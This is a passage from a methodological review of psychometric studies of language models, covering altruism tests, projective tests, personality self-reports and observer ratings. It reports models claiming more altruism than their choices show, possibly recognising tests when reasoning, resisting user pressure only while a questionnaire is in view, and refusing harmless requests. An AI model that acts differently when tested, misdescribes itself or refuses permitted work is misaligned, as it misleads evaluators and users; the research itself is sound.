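Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, gave 24 models from nine providers a word task, a set of choices and a questionnaire, all about altruism. The models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

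| Measure | What the model did | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word association | Sorted 32 words as "self-interest" or "other-interest" | 0.87 on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| Choices | Picked the selfish or the generous option in 17 scenarios | 65.6% generous | 47.9% to 85.4% |
| Self-report | Rated 15 statements from 1 to 7 | 77.5% after rescaling | 45.2% to 92.2% |

The word task does not refer to the model. The positive words include "generous", "selfless" and "altruistic", and the negative ones include "selfish", "greedy" and "self-serving". The score is the share of positive words sorted as other-interest plus the share of negative words sorted as self-interest, minus 1. A model needs only a good vocabulary to score close to 1. It may lose points for thinking carefully about the words, because "cruel" and "callous" are on the negative list but cruelty isn't always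 self-interested. Andric acknowledges that the scores measure explicit associations between word meanings, not unconscious attitudes.

These scores did not significantly predict the choices (correlation 0.22, 95% confidence interval −0.19 to 0.57, *p* = 0.29). Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9 on the word task, which left little variation for predicting the choices. For example, Grok 4 Fast scored 0.99 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96, but they chose generously 56% and 85% of the time. Self-report correlated with the choices at 0.36 (*p* = 0.08), so the indirect measure was no better than the direct one. With only 24 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship for either measure.

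Andric places more weight on the 11.9-point gap between the models' self-reports and their choices. Eighteen models claimed at least five points more altruism than their choices showed, and only one, Llama 3.1 8B, claimed at least five points less. Andric calls this a "virtue signaling gap".

However, the prompt framed each choice as advice to a friend, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". When a pilot added a balanced third option, every model always chose it. In one scenario, the choice is between swimming out to a drowning stranger and waiting for help, and waiting can be good advice. If the other two scenarios in its category pose the same problem, a model that gives safe advice in all three and generous advice everywhere else scores 82%.

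The two percentages also have different units, like the impulsiveness ratings and advice that Taubenfeld and colleagues compared. A model whose ratings average 6 out of 7, after the scorer has recoded the reverse-keyed ones, gets a self-report score of 83%, but it has not predicted that it will recommend the generous option in 83% of dilemmas. Response bias may also widen the gap, because only three of the 15 statements are reverse-keyed. By the formula from Meyer and colleagues, a tendency to agree that added half a point to each rating would raise the self-report score by five percentage points. The gap is therefore weak evidence that models misjudge themselves, although these problems don't as easily explain differences between models, such as the gap of 33 points for Grok 4 Fast and two for GPT-4o.

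### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones tested how this affects association scores, using the word task from Bai and colleagues and the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. Each model completed 50 lists per stereotype, with and without reasoning.

| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
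| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The GPT row compares two different models, so other differences between them may account for part of the drop. The Claude row is better evidence because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. Llama had no such switch, so they told it to think step by step.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with words that are neutral in themselves but often appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" often occurs near words such as "peace", and "cause" near words such as "damage". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model, so it doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. A likely explanation is that reasoning lets a model apply what it learned in training about avoiding stereotypes. This fits the results for individual stereotypes.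 Scores fell most for the notorious stereotype linking race and guilt, and hardly at all for "dark" and "light" skin tones, perhaps because those words also have meanings unrelated to people.

An association score therefore describes a model under a particular setting. Claude had the highest bias of the four models without reasoning and the second lowest with it. A researcher who compares a model that reasons with one that does not may be measuring the effect of the setting. The experiment also does not establish which score is more accurate, since a model that reasons may be less biased or may just be recognising the test. Apsel and Jones did not test associations about the self, but these could be just as sensitive to the setting, because the models that refused to assign bad words to a competitor were already applying a rule about what is proper to say.

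### Stories, inkblots and unfinished sentences

Projective tests are based on the idea that people reveal their own concerns when they interpret something ambiguous. In the best-known picture test, the Thematic Apperception Test from the 1930s, the respondent looks at a drawing of an unclear scene and explains what is happening, what led to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. In the Rorschach test, the respondent describes what an inkblot looks like. In a sentence-completion test, the respondent finishes openings such as "I feel that my father is always ..." in their own words, instead of choosing from a fixed list of answers as in the "never" to "always" items described earlier.

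A rater then has to turn the answer into numbers. One common system for stories, called SCORS-G, has eight scales from 1 to 7, on which higher scores mean healthier functioning. They cover:

- how complex the characters are
- the emotional tone
- investment in relationships
- investment in moral standards
- understanding of why people act as they do
- the handling of aggression
- self-esteem
- the coherence of a character's identity

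These tests are controversial even when used with people. The original picture test had no standard scoring, so psychologists developed many systems whose results are hard to compare, and ratings can depend on the rater's experience and expectations. Defenders say projective tests can reveal things that respondents can't or won't report. They also point to systems such as SCORS-G, on which trained raters agree well. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (Dzega, Elyashar et al., 2026) cites evidence that some SCORS-G scales distinguish psychiatric patients from other people. The same scales correlate with intelligence, so a good score can partly reflect the ability to tell a good story.

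### Testing characters with GenPT

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, adapted all three kinds of test for models that play a character. (This Northeastern University (China) group is separate from the Tianjin and Visa groups discussed earlier.) They wanted to avoid classic pictures that models may have seen in training. When they showed Gemini one of these pictures, it named the test, gave the card number and listed common interpretations. Its reply also mentioned GenPT by name, so it probably had information about the project from the session. That could have prompted it to treat the picture as a psychological test, but would not explain how it identified the card number.

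The researchers used image generators to make 28 scenes and 13 inkblots, and assembled 97 sentence openings. Each character responded to eight scenes, ten inkblots and 20 openings. The personality tests used 15 anime characters, whose trait labels came from a community website, and the tests for depression and suicidal thoughts used 15 simulated counselling clients.

A second model rated the stories with SCORS-G and scored each completed sentence from 0 (well adjusted) to 6 (severely conflicted). For the inkblots, it counted 22 features and combined them into four scores. The relationship score, for example, adds three points for each human figure in motion, two for each cooperative interaction and one for each whole person, and subtracts points for aggression, damage and distorted figures. The second model then converted all the scores into trait or risk levels.

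The inkblot coding has a basic flaw. Some features concern how well an answer fits the shape of the blot, but the coding prompt contains only the text of the answers. Another feature is how common an answer is among people, but newly made inkblots have no norms for this.

To test reliability, Wang and colleagues repeated the assessment with the character in a job interview and in a confidential counselling session. They measured agreement with the neutral version using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also compared the results with the characters' known labels. The table shows both comparisons for ordinary questionnaires and for GenPT with three coding models.

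| Measure | Questionnaire | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Intern-S1-mini | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Big Five (interview, counselling) | 0.84, 0.85 | 0.63, 0.58 | 0.23, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.44 | 0 |
| Agreement, depression | 0.77, 0.76 | −0.17, −0.08 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.20, −0.15 | 0 |
| Agreement, suicidal thoughts | 0.67, 0.79 | −0.11, 0.05 | 0.01, −0.07 | −0.42, −0.05 | 0 |
| Big Five levels correct, of 75 | 28 | 25 | 18 | 22 | 15 |
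| Depression levels correct, of 15 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Suicide-risk levels correct, of 15 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.75 |
| Wrong letters in the four-letter MBTI type | 0.73 | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.67 | 2 |

The researchers emphasise that questionnaire answers about suicidal thoughts shifted systematically towards looking healthy. Of the answers that changed, 71% moved in that direction in the job interview and 88% in the counselling session. GenPT's changes mostly had no consistent direction. But random scores have no consistent direction either, and all six of GenPT's agreement figures (kappa) for depression are below zero. The researchers attribute the low agreement to having only one result per client. A small sample makes kappa imprecise but would not by itself push all the values down to zero.

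The advantage in accuracy is also uncertain. The best result on either mental-health measure is six correct out of 15, and random guessing among the four levels would do at least that well about 15% of the time. On personality, the questionnaire was more accurate with every coding model. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because questionnaire items resemble the character descriptions. They collected ratings from human experts but do not report how well the coding models agreed with the experts.

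GenPT's most informative result comes from giving the test after a longer counselling conversation, which might plausibly make a client seem less depressed. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average depression score shifted by 0.80 when Qwen3-8B coded the answers, by 0.07 when Intern-S1-mini did and not at all when Phi-4-mini did. All three models coded the same answers, so the difference came entirely from the rater.

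### Fifteen models write about seven pictures

Dzega and colleagues tested models without giving them a persona. They asked fifteen models that can interpret images, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write stories about seven of the classic cards. Each model wrote three stories per card for each of three wordings of the instruction, or 63 in total, each in a new conversation.

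They checked their raters more carefully than Wang and colleagues did. From a larger set of candidates, they chose four models that agreed well with one another, then compared them with trained human raters on 90 stories from the SCORS-G guidelines. The models' ratings differed from the human ratings by about 0.6 points on average, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.68. This agreement is useful, but the differences between the tested models were not much larger than the typical rating error. Averaging over 63 stories reduces random errors, but it doesn't correct a rater's consistent bias toward a certain kind of story.

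The stories scored highest on understanding social causes, complexity of characters and coherence of identity, averaging 6.2 to 6.4. They scored lowest on aggression, self-esteem and moral standards, averaging 4.9 to 5.5. The researchers conclude that models fail to perceive and regulate aggression, which is a strong claim to base on scores above the middle of the scale. They suggest that developers' training makes models avoid hostile themes, but say they can't distinguish avoidance from inability. A third possibility is that many of the stories contained no aggression. GenPT's coding instructions assign a neutral 4 when a story has no evidence on a scale. If the raters here followed a similar rule, peaceful stories would lower the average.

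Overall scores ranged from 5.1 for Llama 3.2 90B to 6.7 for GPT-5. Larger and newer models generally scored higher, though GPT-4.1 (5.8) scored below GPT-4o mini (5.9). The ranking seems to reflect writing ability more than personality. GPT-5 was one of the four raters, so it helped grade its own stories. However, two other raters, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received middling scores, so self-preference cannot explain the whole ranking.

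### The model, the picture, the plot and the rater

A story's score can depend on the picture as well as on the writer. In the study by Dzega and colleagues, the stories with the lowest average scores were about cards showing a silhouette at a bright window (5.5) and a figure huddled on the floor beside a gun (5.7). People also tend to tell darker stories about these cards. Using the same cards for every model makes comparisons between models fair, but a model's absolute score depends on which cards the researcher picked.

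The instructions and the conventions of fiction also affect the score. The standard instruction is to include causes, thoughts, feelings and an ending. Stories score higher on SCORS-G when they explain why people act and describe their inner lives, so a model that follows instructions well will score well. Stories also need a problem to resolve, so a frightened character may reflect only the conventions of plot. Researchers could estimate this effect by asking each model for a comedy and a tragedy about the same picture. If the score changed more between genres than between models, it would be a poor measure of the models' traits.

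Results from different raters are hard to compare. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) also used SCORS-G, with Llama 3.1 405B as the rater, and GPT-4o's stories mostly scored between 3 and 5. In the study by Dzega and colleagues, the smaller GPT-4o mini averaged 5.9. This gap is larger than the whole range among the 15 models, but the two studies used different cards as well as different raters, so it cannot be attributed to either difference.

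Counting words avoids relying on a rater's judgement. In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) told GPT-3.5 to play either an extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open character or one with the opposite traits, and to write an 800-word personal story. A program counted words in 62 categories, such as pronouns and positive emotions. A simple classifier identified the character from these counts alone with 98.5% accuracy. This accuracy may partly come from stories that stated the assigned trait outright ("as an extrovert, I am..."), although the prompt had told the model not to.

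The classifier's accuracy fell to 66% (guessing would give 50%) when each character read a story by its opposite before writing its own. The assigned traits had not changed, but reading one page of someone else's writing hid most of the difference between the characters' stories. Raters can also code traits from ordinary conversation, which likewise contains another person's words.

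## Comparing self-reports with behaviour and observers' ratings

A questionnaire score or a story rating is of little use until researchers compare it with what the model does. They do this by giving the model a task and measuring its behaviour, or by showing its replies to people or other models and asking for ratings. For most traits, self-reports have matched neither well. The exceptions are narrow. Stated intentions about a particular task can predict behaviour in that task, mostly while the questionnaire is still in the conversation, and self-reports may give some indication of how much unrequested material models add to their replies.

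### Ranking models and following one model

A score can be valid in two ways. It can rank models in the same order as their behaviour does, which helps someone choosing between models. It can also rise and fall with one model's behaviour as its instructions change, which helps a developer adjusting a prompt. A test can be valid in one of these ways but not the other.

Suppose three models take a questionnaire on caution twice, and a researcher counts how many borderline requests each declines. The researcher then adds "be careful" to the instructions and repeats the exercise.

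| Model | Self-rated caution, two runs | Requests declined | Self-rated caution, told to be careful | Requests declined, told to be careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.4, 4.5 | 10% | 4.8 | 20% |
| B | 3.5, 3.4 | 20% | 3.9 | 30% |
| C | 2.4, 2.5 | 30% | 2.9 | 40% |

Across the three models, scores from the two runs correlate at 0.99, so the test is very reliable. But it ranks the models in exactly the wrong order, with A calling itself the most cautious while declining the fewest requests. More runs would only make this order look more certain. Within each model, though, the score rises when the model declines more requests, so a developer could still use it to check that the new instruction had an effect.

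Even a valid test may correlate only modestly with behaviour. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, correlations between broad traits and specific behaviours in people rarely exceed about 0.20, while the intention to do a particular thing correlates with doing it at about 0.47. A weak correlation between a model's extraversion score and its choices in a card game would therefore not distinguish the model from people.

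### Personality scores and five measures of behaviour

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave twelve assistant-trained models the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation. (This is not the group that studied data contamination.) The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers then measured five kinds of behaviour:

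- Risk-taking: how many of 32 cards the model turns over when good cards earn points and bad ones cost points.
- Stereotyping: how it pairs words with social groups, in a version of the task from Bai and colleagues.
- Epistemic honesty: how closely its confidence in factual answers matches its accuracy.
- Self-reflective honesty: whether it states the same confidence when it reviews an answer.
- Sycophancy: whether it changes its answer to a moral dilemma after reading a user's opposite opinion.

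Each model completed everything under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeated run. The researchers used research on people to predict the direction of each link between a trait and a task. For example, more self-regulation should mean less risk-taking, and more agreeableness should mean more sycophancy.

About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from people, where chance would give 50%. Across all associations, significant or not, Qwen3 235B matched the human pattern 82% of the time and was the only model clearly above chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but their confidence intervals included 50%.

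With the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make about 5% of associations significant, so the 24% suggests that the scores had some connection with behaviour. However, repeated runs of one model resemble each other, which can make an association look more certain than it is. The 52% shows that nobody could have predicted the direction of that connection from human psychology. A reversed association is not necessarily an error, since a developer might train an assistant to be both warm and firm, and its agreeableness would then go with less sycophancy.

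The self-reported scores may also have varied too little across the 27 settings to track behaviour. If a model's agreeableness score stays between 4.4 and 4.6 whatever the prompt and temperature, it will barely change even when the model's sycophancy does. Han and colleagues produced larger differences by telling the models to be agreeable. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness then multiplied the odds that a model had received this instruction by about 37 to 81, depending on the instruction's wording. The same increase in sycophancy multiplied those odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. Telling models to show self-regulation likewise raised their self-reported self-regulation without reliably changing their risk-taking.

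So the instruction changed what the models said about themselves far more than what they did in these tasks. This is more surprising for some tasks than others. A kind person can keep a moral judgement when someone disagrees, and a model playing a kind person could reasonably do the same.

### Traits written for models

If human trait words such as "outgoing" have no clear meaning for an assistant, its self-ratings may not predict its behaviour, even if it could describe its habits accurately in other terms. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests this with items about habits that earlier research had documented in models, such as refusing harmless requests or agreeing with users too readily. One item reads "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The items describe tendencies instead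 of feelings, and they avoid words such as "always" and "unnecessarily" that would make every model give the same answer.

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered 240 such items 30 times each. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose answers rise and fall together, and kept 100 items in five groups. The result was excellent by the usual standards, with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93 for every group and a correlation of at least 0.965 between scores from the first 15 runs and scores from the last 15.

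To measure behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. One request asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model could answer with or without strong opinions. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the five traits. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each rated the full set, except for replies from their own developer's models.

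| Trait | What a high scorer claims | Self-report and human ratings | Highest correlation the measures allow | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapts to the user, gives structure, engages | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses ambiguous requests, takes care | −0.14 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
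| Boldness | Original, confident, opinionated | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The fourth column shows the highest correlation that a perfect self-report could have with the raters' average, calculated with the formula for unreliable measures given earlier. This ceiling is below 1 when raters disagree. Guardedness has the highest ceiling, at 0.78, because people rated it most consistently, yet self-reported guardedness correlated with their ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 0.27 standard deviations more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded.

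Across the five traits, the average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Self-report seemed to agree with observers only on verbosity, where agreement reached 71% of its ceiling. That result is uncertain, because its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Comparing the models on each request separately gives some further support, since the correlation was positive for 13 of the 20 requests and averaged 0.22.

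The models' self-reports seem to be a poor guide to how long their replies are. Self-reported verbosity correlated with word count at only 0.12. It correlated somewhat better, at 0.35, with how often a model offered to do more, which fits a scale made up largely of items about unrequested extras.

Items about caveats and refusals mostly failed to predict caveats and refusals, so unsuitable human vocabulary can't be the whole explanation for why self-reports fail to predict behaviour, though it could still be part of it. Contreras does not claim that the new items predict behaviour better than human ones, and the main comparison with behaviour includes only the new items.

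The five traits are also less closely tied to behaviour than their origin suggests, because research on behaviour supplied the topics of the items but the models' answers determined how the items were grouped. Responsiveness draws on 11 of the 12 topics and looks much like a general claim to be a good assistant. Models may well vary on this trait when they describe themselves but vary in quite different ways when they answer users. A stricter test would first group the models' replies to users and then write items for each group.

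The lack of a positive overall correlation for guardedness may partly reflect the choice of requests, since most of the 20 gave a model little reason to refuse anything. On the four requests that Contreras aimed at guardedness, self-report and human ratings correlated at 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Each model had only six to nine ratings on these requests, so Contreras treats this as a hypothesis for later work. An earlier version of the analysis found a positive correlation for guardedness across all requests, but it had failed to reverse-score some items, and the correlation disappeared when this was corrected.

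### Asking about one task at a time

Self-reports may also predict behaviour poorly because the questions are too general. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, by many of the same researchers as *The Personality Illusion*, compares the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In that theory, people's intentions predict what they do, and their intentions depend on whether they approve of the action, feel social pressure to do it and think they can do it. Questions based on the theory name the action and the setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, whereas a Big Five item might be about whether the model is cautious.

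The experiment varied three things with two versions each, which psychologists call a 2×2×2 design.

| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Big Five traits | Attitudes and intentions about the task |
| Session | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | Questionnaire and task in separate conversations |
| Identity prompt | General system prompts, with varied temperature and random seed | Thirty character descriptions |

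Eleven models did tasks on risk, sycophancy, honesty and stereotyping. For each task, the specific questions described one of two policies, such as relying on one's own judgement or deferring when uncertain. The researchers then scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the policy it had just been asked about. They calculated each correlation within a single model, from about 54 observations, and averaged the results over models. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with the answers. The table gives the results with general system prompts.

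| Task | Specific self-report used | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyping | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a shared conversation, the correlations for the first three tasks averaged 0.40, within the usual range for people's intentions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Unreliable scores do not explain these low correlations, since the Big Five scales were about as internally consistent when the models played characters as they are in people.

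For sycophancy, self-reports seem to have matched behaviour because both were collected in the same conversation. The models gave similar self-reports in both kinds of session (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour in one kind did not predict their behaviour in the other (−0.02). Several models almost never gave in to another person's opinion while the questionnaire was in view, but did so 75–100% of the time in a new conversation. Someone who tested them only in a shared session would have concluded that they resist pressure and describe themselves accurately.

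It is less clear that the models were matching their own earlier answers. The questionnaire also described a policy, which they may have adopted simply because they had read it. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the questions in the conversation but replacing the model's answers with opposite ones. If the behaviour changed to fit the new answers, the model would be matching what it appeared to have said. The questions alone would probably be enough to explain the behaviour if it stayed the same.

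Some of these correlations are hard to interpret because the scoring combines answers about two policies in each one. For example, a model could always produce 80% stereotyped word pairs, whatever the questionnaire asks.

| | Policy: categorise without bias | Policy: answer quickly and intuitively |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to follow the policy, from 1 to 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Stereotyped pairs | 80% | 80% |
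| Fit between behaviour and policy | 20% | 80% |

If the model repeats these answers in every setting, its intention and its behaviour will correlate at −1, although its behaviour never changes. The researchers liken the negative result for stereotyping to a pattern in people, in which some of those who try hardest to suppress a bias show more of it. The simpler explanation is that the models approved of being unbiased but produced the same stereotypes regardless. Their stereotyping was almost identical in the two sessions, with a correlation of 0.98.

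To check for such effects, the researchers tested whether a larger gap between the intentions for the two policies went with a larger gap in behaviour. It did for the card game, with a correlation of 0.46, but not for sycophancy, where the correlation was −0.02 even in a shared conversation. The original correlation of 0.47 therefore seems to come from a general preference for one policy over the other, with stronger intentions doing little to predict stronger effects.

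Honesty is the best candidate for self-knowledge that lasts beyond one conversation, but the check does not work for honesty because the two policies, keeping confidence calibrated and keeping it stable, are not opposites. A model that always preferred stability, and always scored better on stability than on calibration, would show a positive correlation in any session. The researchers call the honesty result provisional, and it also depends on a few models. In separate sessions, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97, while seven of the other eight models had correlations of 0.15 or below.

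When the models played characters, their self-reports became more stable between conversations in three quarters of the comparisons, but no model that had lost its overall connection between self-report and behaviour regained it. For honesty, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

All of this concerns changes within a single model. When the researchers instead compared the models' averages, Big Five neuroticism did predict caution in the card game, with a standardised coefficient of 0.63. But this was one of eight such comparisons among only 11 models, and the largest of the other seven coefficients, between openness and stereotyping, was strongly in the unexpected direction. Still, a trait score that doesn't track any changes within a model might help to rank models on some task, which would be the reverse of the invented caution test.

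### Observers who talk with the model

Psychologists often ask a person's friends, relatives or colleagues to rate them. *Beyond Self-Reports* cites a 2010 review by Connelly and Ones in which such ratings often predicted academic and job performance better than self-ratings did. The paper adapts this method to models. GPT-4o played 100 characters. Each had a level from 1 to 6 on every Big Five trait, and the prompt expressed these levels through adjectives such as "timid" and "silent". Fifteen other GPT-4o agents acted as each character's friends, relatives and colleagues. Every observer talked with the character in five scenarios, then rated it on a 50-item questionnaire. The character rated itself on the same questionnaire.

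The researchers compared both sets of ratings with the assigned profiles, and with ratings from people who had read the dialogues.

| Trait | Self-report and assigned profile | Observers and assigned profile | Self-report and human ratings | Observers and human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
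| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

For conscientiousness, self-report and the observers correlated with the profile at 0.95 and 0.85, and self-report was marginally closer to the human ratings.

Which method was more accurate depends on what the ratings are supposed to match. Self-reports matched the assigned profile more closely on every trait, but this was an easy task because the model's prompt contained the profile. A model playing a character described as "timid", for example, only has to disagree that it is the life of the party. The observers' ratings more closely matched the impression the dialogues made on people, at least for openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, but the observers had the advantage of judging the same conversations as the human raters.

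Suppose a character's prompt calls it imaginative, but the character talks only about train times. If it rates itself "very imaginative" and an observer rates it "not very imaginative", both ratings are accurate, because the self-rating matches the prompt and the observer's rating matches the conversation. A developer checking whether the model has understood its role would want the self-rating, while one who wants to know what users will experience would want the observer's. Neither rating describes GPT-4o without an assigned character.

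The observers' ratings also qualify Han and colleagues' finding that personas barely affect behaviour. On four traits, the ratings closely followed the assigned levels (0.84 to 0.86), so the characters did talk differently. A persona may easily change a model's manner in conversation while barely changing its choices in a card game or a moral dilemma.

### When raters share the same mistake

Adding observers reduces error only if the observers make different mistakes. Suppose each observer's rating has an error variance of *v*, and a share *c* of that variance comes from a mistake they all make. The average of *n* observers then has an error variance of

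*v*(*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*).

If 30% of the variance is shared, averaging the ratings of seven observers reduces it to 0.40*v* and averaging fifteen reduces it to 0.35*v*, but no number of observers can bring it below 0.30*v*. *Beyond Self-Reports* found that ratings improved little after five to seven observers, and recommends that number as the best. The improvement would also level off if all the observers shared a mistaken idea of how a neurotic person talks, as copies of one model easily could. The model playing the character might share that idea too, and its performance would then convince the observers more than it would convince people.

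Contreras had people and three different models rate the same replies, which makes it possible to look for such mistakes. On the 300 replies that people rated, the correlation between human and model ratings of single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging over each model's replies raised the correlations to between 0.38 and 0.78. These figures are somewhat inflated because Contreras chose the 300 replies to include high, middling and low scores from the model raters. People also did not agree very well with one another, so some of the disagreement between people and models comes from noise in the human ratings.

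The model raters' verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters. The models seem to have treated long replies as verbose, while people paid more attention to whether the length was useful or to other features of the text.

The results for responsiveness show how a shared mistake could mislead a validation study. Self-reported responsiveness correlated with the model raters' scores at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for tests on all five traits. Length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain it. Contreras suggests that training may give models a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which they could apply both when describing themselves and when rating one another. A researcher who had used only model raters would have concluded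 that self-report was fairly accurate. Checking that the three raters agreed would not have revealed a shared mistake, because raters with the same mistaken standard would still agree.

Counting words or phrases requires no raters, but the counts also need checking. Contreras compiled a list of phrases that signal refusal, and people tended to rate models that used more of these phrases as less guarded, with a correlation of −0.42. The list had probably picked up polite deflections, so it could not be used to measure caution.

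### Direct and indirect questions against the same behaviour

To find out whether indirect questions describe a model better than direct ones, researchers have to give the same models both kinds and compare the answers to each with the same behaviour. Contreras gave the 25 models both the 240 direct statements and 60 scenario items, which asked them to choose which of four replies they would most likely give. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, so they can't both be accurate measures of the same tendencies. Some of the disagreement may come from the particular scenarios chosen, since each tendency had only five. Contreras compared only the direct statements with the 2,500 replies, so the study cannot show which format was closer to the models' behaviour.

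Two studies described earlier did make the full comparison, with different results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, forced choices between situations predicted behaviour better than direct questions did. In Andric's study of altruism, sorting words predicted behaviour no better than a questionnaire did. The two tasks are very different, so an advantage for one indirect method can't be assumed for another. Neither study tested similarity judgements or statements matched for desirability.

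Such comparisons can also favour an indirect method unfairly. If the researcher measures behaviour with multiple-choice dilemmas, a test made of multiple-choice dilemmas may predict it just because the two share a format, and a model's tendency to pick the first option would strengthen the match. Measuring behaviour with open-ended replies in a separate conversation, rated by people who have seen neither score, would reduce this advantage for a situational test.
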